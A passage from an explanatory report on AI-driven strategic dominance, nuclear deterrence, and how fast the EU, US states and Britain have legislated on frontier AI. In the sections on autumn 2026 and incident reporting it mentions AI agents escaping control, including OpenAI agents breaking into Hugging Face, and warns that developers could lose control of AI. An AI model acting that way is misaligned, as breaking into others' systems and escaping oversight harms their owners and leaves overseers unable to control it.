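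That danger is the most serious objection. Suppose a government counts domination by its rival as a loss of 100 and nuclear war as a loss of 1,000. It believes that a missile strike would certainly stop the rival's project but has a 5 percent chance of starting a nuclear war. The strike has an expected loss of 50, so it makes sense only if the government thinks the project has more than a 50 percent chance of leading to domination. Spies can rarely offer that much confidence about unfinished research. If the government waits for better evidence, the project may finish first.

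A quiet cyberattack carries less risk of war, so a government could justify it on much weaker evidence. But well-funded AI projects will probably become harder to hack, partly because their own AI can find and fix flaws. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that governments would then stop treating missiles as a last resort. They still think deterrence deserves study, especially as a way to gain time if a catastrophe or a rival's dominance seemed close.

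The threat may therefore work best against a large, visible project that a government has openly described as a bid for dominance. It would work less well against a company that improves its products a little every month, since no single step would seem worth a war. Small seizures of territory have succeeded for much the same reason.

### Factories, weapons and nuclear deterrence

A leader would still have to turn better software into power over other countries, and much of this requires physical construction. According to figures Sytsma collected, a chip factory takes 2.5 to 6.5 years to build, and a data center takes 15 months to 5.5 years. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who doubt that countries can quickly convert AI advances into military dominance, because military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of important weapons such as drones.

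The United States increased its yearly output of military aircraft about fourteenfold between 1940 and 1943, while the whole country prepared for war and then fought it. A leader with excellent AI might do better by designing simpler weapons and running factories with robots. But robots have improved more slowly than software, and ordinary factories have to build the first ones. Rivals could see new factories and would have months or years to build their own.

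Some kinds of attack don't require factories, so an AI that could disable a country's power grid and communications at once would give its owner great leverage within days of being completed. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "subnuclear dominance", because the victim would still have its nuclear weapons. They distinguish it from a "strategic monopoly", in which the leader can also prevent nuclear retaliation.

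Preventing retaliation is extremely difficult. Suppose a rival has 200 nuclear warheads that it can launch after being attacked, and the leader has a 99 percent chance of stopping each one. On average two would get through, and the chance that none would is only about 13 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of stopping them all, the leader would need about a 99.95 percent chance of stopping each warhead. It could not fully test its defenses beforehand, and a single failure might destroy a city.

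AI might help the leader find submarines by combining data from many sensors, locate mobile missile launchers, or improve missile defenses. But the leader would need nearly all of these to work at the same time. Its rival could respond with more missiles or decoys, or with weapons delivered by other means, and most of these countermeasures already exist. Patell and Guest consider it "not at all clear" that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, mainly for this reason.

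Nuclear weapons therefore make outright conquest unlikely, at least for some time, but they protect only the countries that have them or have reliable allies who do. They also do little against economic pressure. A government is unlikely to start a nuclear war because a foreign company has taken over most of its industries, and an AI leader could become very powerful through a long series of such gains.

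Fear of a decisive advantage could be dangerous even if the advantage is impossible. A government that expected to lose its independence might start a war while it still had a chance of winning. Patell and Guest note that experts differ widely on how likely this is. They propose that the United States try to show that it would not threaten other countries' survival even if it could. A public promise would help somewhat, but a country with overwhelming power may no longer care about its reputation, and its next leaders may not share the intentions of those who made the promise. Physical limits on what the United States could do with its AI would be more convincing, but some depend on technology that nobody has invented.

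An intelligence explosion might also leave no government or company in control of the resulting AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that it would leave little time for testing and so increase the risk that developers lose control of their AI. The leader and its rivals would then all need to respond to the AI.

### Could AI speed up the response?

Rivals could also use AI to search satellite images for new data centers, translate and compare negotiating positions, and draft an agreement overnight. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes building AI tools for negotiation and group decisions now, so that governments know and trust them before a crisis.

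In the earlier example, rivals need 12 months to respond, including seven to notice and agree, but the leader consolidates its gains in ten. If AI halves those seven months, the rivals need eight and a half months in total and respond in time. But if AI also lets the leader consolidate twice as fast, they have only five months and respond three and a half months too late, compared with two months too late without AI.

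Agreement is probably the hardest part to speed up, because governments would still have to trust one another and win over their own voters. The 13-day Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours if events had moved ten times faster. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the American decisions, believed that a choice made within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". Better advice from AI might have helped, but the president would still have needed time to question it.

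Governments can avoid some of this delay by agreeing now on what information developers must share and how to respond if one of them passes a certain level of capability. AI could then monitor the agreement much faster than human inspectors, while people still made the final decisions.

All of this assumes that the rivals have good AI of their own. If the members of a coalition depend on the leader's models, the leader can cut off their access or offer them a weaker version, and they would be unwise to trust those models for advice on how to stop the leader. Hugging Face escaped a milder version of this problem in July 2026 only because it could switch from Anthropic's models to a downloadable Chinese one.

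## How quickly governments have responded to frontier AI, 2022–2026

Governments have more power over AI developers than any competitor does, but they must notice a change and agree on a response before they can use that power. Since 2022, a few have passed laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The European Union and California have rules in force, and rules in New York and Illinois will take effect on 1 January 2027. The US Congress has passed no comparable law.

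### Capability and law side by side

Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a collection of unpublished mathematics problems. Its hardest part, Tier 4, began with 50 research-level problems, some of which could take experts weeks to solve, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. In July 2025 the best model scored 6.3 percent (Wolf 2025, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*), which is 3 of the 48 problems Epoch keeps private. Fourteen months later the best score was 98 percent, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of that model.

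The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI corrected some problems and removed others in June 2026. Epoch now lists 43 problems in Tier 4, two of them public. Astra's score before rounding was 97.6 percent, which is equivalent to solving 40 of the 41 private problems.

OpenAI also paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the original 48 private problems, with their solutions. If this access had helped its models, they should have done better on those 28 than on the 20 that Epoch had held back. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 percent of the 28 and 55 percent of the 20.

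METR, a research organization that tests AI models, measures AI progress by a model's "time horizon", the time a human expert would need for a software task that the model completes in about half of its attempts. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) puts the horizon at about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. In January, Cotra had predicted a horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, but by March this already seemed much too low.

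The twelve-hour figure is very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that plausible errors in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but change the doubling time by less than 10 percent.

| Date | Capability | Law |
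| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2021 | GPT-3 is less than a year old | The European Commission proposes the AI Act |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | The EU is still negotiating the Act |
| July–September 2025 | Best Tier 4 score: 6% | EU duties for general-purpose models begin; California enacts SB 53 |
| October–December 2025 | 19%; time horizon about 5 hours | The Commission proposes to delay parts of the AI Act; New York enacts the RAISE Act |
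| January–March 2026 | 38%; about 12 hours | SB 53 takes effect |
| June–July 2026 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 | The EU adopts the delay; Illinois enacts SB 315 |
| August–September 2026 | 98% | The Commission gains the power to fine developers of general-purpose models |
| January 2027 | | The RAISE Act and SB 315 take effect |
| December 2027 | | The first EU rules for high-risk systems apply |

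Neither measure will be much use for tracking AI progress over the next few years, because a test on which the best model misses only one question can't show how much better its successor is. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Regulators who rely on public tests may therefore notice the next large advance more slowly than the last one.

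### Where the time went in the EU AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The Commission's original proposal focused on high-risk systems. National governments and the European Parliament later added a chapter on general-purpose models.

| Part of the lag | General-purpose models | High-risk systems |
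| --- | --- | --- |
| Noticing | 6 months, from ChatGPT's release to Parliament's draft rules in June 2023 | 14 months, from the Commission's white paper of February 2020 to its proposal |
| Agreeing | 13 months, to publication of the Act in July 2024 | 39 months, to publication |
| Mobilizing | 13 months, to the first duties in August 2025 | 41 months, to the first duties in December 2027 |
| Taking effect | 12 months, until the Commission could impose fines | Not yet known |
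| Total | 44 months | Almost 8 years before any effect |

The boundaries between the parts are somewhat a matter of judgment, because officials had been discussing general-purpose models before ChatGPT and many developers began to comply before they could be fined. But the table shows that noticing took the least time. Talks on general-purpose models nearly broke down in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy argued that developers should regulate themselves. Negotiators reached a deal about three weeks later.

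The gap between publishing the high-risk rules and applying them will be even longer than the negotiations were. Companies can show that they comply by following technical standards. European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing since updated, describes the delays in writing those standards. In May 2023, the Commission asked two European standards bodies to write them by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and were still working on the rest.

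The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The start date moved from August 2026 to December 2027 for the first group of systems, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The EU did this partly because standards were missing and national authorities were slow to prepare. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* also links the changes to a political debate over how to balance innovation and competitiveness against public protection.

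The postponement accounts for 16 months of a process lasting almost eight years. If the standards had arrived on time, the first high-risk rules would still have applied about six and a half years after the white paper.

The rules for general-purpose models moved faster partly because the Commission did not wait for standards. Independent experts drafted a code of practice with help from developers and published it in July 2025, so developers had guidance when their duties began. Following the code does not give a company the same legal protection as following a standard, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested standards for these models.

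### What the American states asked for

California's SB 53 took effect just under a year after it was introduced. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers. The law passed quickly because it leaves most of the hard decisions to the companies. Each developer writes its own framework, so legislators did not have to wait for technical standards.

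SB 53 was California's second attempt at a frontier AI safety law. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, after much of the industry strongly opposed it. He signed SB 53 exactly a year later.

New York's RAISE Act took longer, although legislators acted quickly. Both chambers passed it in June 2025, three months after its introduction. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) gives the maximum for later violations as $3 million. The law takes effect 22 months after its introduction and 18 months after the legislature passed it.

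New York has used some of that time to prepare. It opened a registration portal on 10 November 2026, and a week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports. A regulator that starts work on the day its law takes effect usually then needs months to hire staff.

Illinois went further than either state on audits. SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028.

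### Autumn 2026: promises, proposals and rules

In September 2026, leading AI developers themselves began asking for restraint. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on the leading companies to slow down, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman wanted to give safety measures time to catch up. *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) connects these calls with growing reports of AI agents escaping control, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta played down the danger.

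On 29 September, President Donald Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord at the White House. The companies promised to maintain strong internal controls, have an outside auditor assess them, and set up board committees to read the findings. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, note that the companies were already doing some of this or had previously promised to.

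Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means the government can't fine a company for ignoring it. The text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. The accord came within weeks of Amodei's appeal because nobody had to draft a statute or win a vote. It could still have some effect if directors took the audits seriously, or if investors and customers punished a company that failed one.

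The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would be binding, but it is only a bill. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented it on 23 September, the same day technology executives urged the United Nations to act, as Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. It would permanently ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out humanity's disempowerment. It would also pause development of other advanced AI until a new federal agency had rules in place. Individuals who broke the law could face 20 years in prison. Current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the bill, but Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thinks it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules.

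On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed that members of the G20 group of large economies, which Britain will chair in 2027, agree on a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents; independent experts can check developers' work; and AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors. These are principles, and there is no text to sign yet.

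Burnham acted after a briefing from the UK AI Security Institute. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute said current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

Even so, Britain has put off its own AI law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek international agreement first, despite pressure from Parliament. One reason to wait is that a British law alone would do little about models built in California or China. But waiting makes British law depend on agreement among many governments, the slowest part of the response lag. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) points out that the plan needs the United States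 and China, but Trump said in September that he had not wanted to do anything with China because America was ahead. The week before, the two countries had agreed only to set up a channel for handling AI incidents.

### Is law bound to lag behind?

Judging by dates alone, the common claim that law can't keep up with technology is mostly right. The best Tier 4 score rose from 6 to 98 percent in 14 months. SB 53 took effect less than 14 months after it was introduced, but the RAISE Act will take 22 months, and even the first parts of the AI Act took nearly four years.

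But a law doesn't have to change each time a model improves. A duty to report dangerous incidents is as useful for a model that scores 98 percent as for one that scores 6 percent. Rules with numerical thresholds go out of date much sooner. The RAISE Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third each year, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates, then after 18 months an equally capable model needs about a fifth as much. By the time the law takes effect, a developer could stay well below the threshold while matching a model that was just above it when legislators voted.

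The speed of legislation also depends on how much legislators want it. The EU took 39 months to pass the AI Act but only about seven to pass the amendment that postponed its high-risk rules. The Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025, Parliament approved it in mid-June 2026 (European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026)), and national governments gave final approval later that month (EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026)). The amendment was much simpler, which explains part of the difference, but legislators also had a deadline because the high-risk rules would otherwise have applied that August.

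The same amendment also bans "nudifier" apps. In late December 2025, people began using Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make large numbers of sexual images of real women and children. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within about two weeks. European legislators responded by adding the ban to the Omnibus, and it took effect on 2 December 2026, eleven months after the scandal. They could move this fast because the harm was obvious, hardly anyone defended it, and a suitable bill was already before them.

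Regulators have been faster still when they already had the powers they needed. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, ten days after a leak of ChatGPT users' information. The authority used a European privacy law that had applied since 2018. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy and restored it four weeks later with an age check and clearer privacy notices. In January 2025, the authority ordered a block on DeepSeek's app ten days after the release of R1.

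These orders were narrow, and the Italian cases also show how quickly a gain can become permanent. The authority could stop DeepSeek from offering its app in Italy, but anyone who had downloaded the open-weight R1 model could keep running it. No regulator can recall copies from thousands of private machines, so a rule can restrict an open-weight model effectively only if it applies before the model is released.

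Britain also acted quickly after a cyberattack on its work and pensions ministry in late November 2026. Burnham said, while investigations were still under way, that the speed and nature of the attack suggested the use of AI tools. Within about a week, he had ordered an investigation into the attack and a review of every department's defenses. But Parliament had still not passed the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill more than two years after the government announced it in July 2024.

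Some governments are slow because they would rather not regulate. Trump said on 29 September that he would never "stifle" AI and that the United States was "leading by a lot." A government that expects to gain from its companies' lead has little reason to restrain them, even though it is best able to. Apart from the race, opponents of regulation can also point out that a badly designed rule can burden small companies and prevent useful products without making anyone safer. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) criticizes the AI Act for demanding too much of high-risk systems, and the Omnibus for delaying these requirements without fixing them. If Raposo is right, Europe's delay has done some good, though it would have done more if legislators had used it to improve the rules.

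Legislatures are slower than AI developers, and standards bodies have been slower still. But Newsom's veto, Hochul's negotiations and Britain's decision to wait were political choices, and choosing differently could have saved months or years in each case. The claim that law always lags is therefore too strong.

### Agencies and thresholds

A standing agency of experts can save time because legislators don't have to study each new model themselves. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, already had staff who tested frontier models, and it could brief the prime minister while the G20 agenda was still open. Burnham is also offering the institute's expertise to other countries. But the institute tests models by agreement with their developers and cannot stop a release, so it helps a government notice a danger sooner without speeding up its response.

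The agency proposed by Sanders and Casar in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would have far more authority. It would monitor frontier systems at every stage, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Developers normally continue working while regulators write the rules, so a slow regulator leaves the public exposed. Under the bill, developers would have to wait for the regulator, so delay would hurt them instead. They would then have good reason to help the agency finish, but the agency would have less reason to hurry, and developers in other countries could continue.

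The bill's definition of superintelligence covers systems that match human abilities across many tasks. Officials would have to decide whether models already on sale meet it, and if they decide wrongly, they could shut down a harmless product or permit a dangerous one.

An agency may also adopt the industry's point of view, a process economists call regulatory capture. Most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them, usually for much higher pay than a government offers, and an official who hopes to join one of those companies later may hesitate to offend it. Voters cannot remove agency officials directly, and few legislators know enough to question them closely.

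Another proposal is to attach duties to capability thresholds, so that a model's performance on a test automatically triggers stricter rules. This would avoid the problem of a fixed computing-power threshold, but regulators would learn what a model can do only after training, whereas they know before training begins how much computing power a company plans to use.

Companies already use such thresholds internally. According to the Chinese news report *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分* (李, 2026), OpenAI announced in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. OpenAI began releasing the model two days later. A legal threshold could have given a government agency time to check the safeguards before the release.

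Test scores are also noisy. Suppose stricter rules apply to any model that solves at least half of 41 problems, and a model has a 45 percent chance of solving each. By luck alone, it will reach the threshold in about one run out of four. A model with a 55 percent chance will miss the threshold equally often, and if its developer can run the test three times and report the lowest score, the model will avoid the stricter rules about 60 percent of the time. Using more problems would reduce the error, and having the agency run the test would prevent the developer from choosing which score to report. Independent testing can be hard to arrange, however. A developer paid for FrontierMath, for example, and could see many of the answers.

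### Faster reports and AI for regulators

Deadlines for reporting incidents have become shorter with each new law. California allows 15 days and New York will allow 72 hours. Britain's pending bill would require essential services and some of their suppliers to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours.

A short reporting deadline helps only after a company recognizes that it has an incident. OpenAI took weeks to understand what its agents were doing before they broke into Hugging Face, and a 72-hour rule would not have shortened that time. It is also unclear whether New York's law would have covered the event. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. OpenAI would have had to report it only if another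 part of the definition applied. A lower threshold would catch more warnings before anyone died, but officials would also have to sort through many trivial reports.

New York exempts these reports from its public records law. Companies will probably be more candid if competitors and hackers cannot read what they submit, but the exemption leaves the public with little way of knowing whether the state responded well, or at all. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. Officials in other states could then notice patterns, including any that New York had missed, without waiting for a new law.

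Regulators could also use AI to sort incident reports, compare each new version of a company's safety framework with the last, or test a model within hours of getting access to it. Much of this work is routine enough for current models. But it would be unwise to assess a company's safety using only that company's AI, which might share the faults the regulator is looking for.

Mistakes also spread faster when software makes the decisions. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian program Robodebt compared welfare payments with averaged income data and sent debt notices to hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom owed nothing. Officials had largely removed the human checks that used to catch such errors, and recipients had to prove that the notices were wrong. A regulator that used AI to find possible violations but left penalties to its staff would be slower than Robodebt, but companies and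 members of the public would have someone to appeal to.
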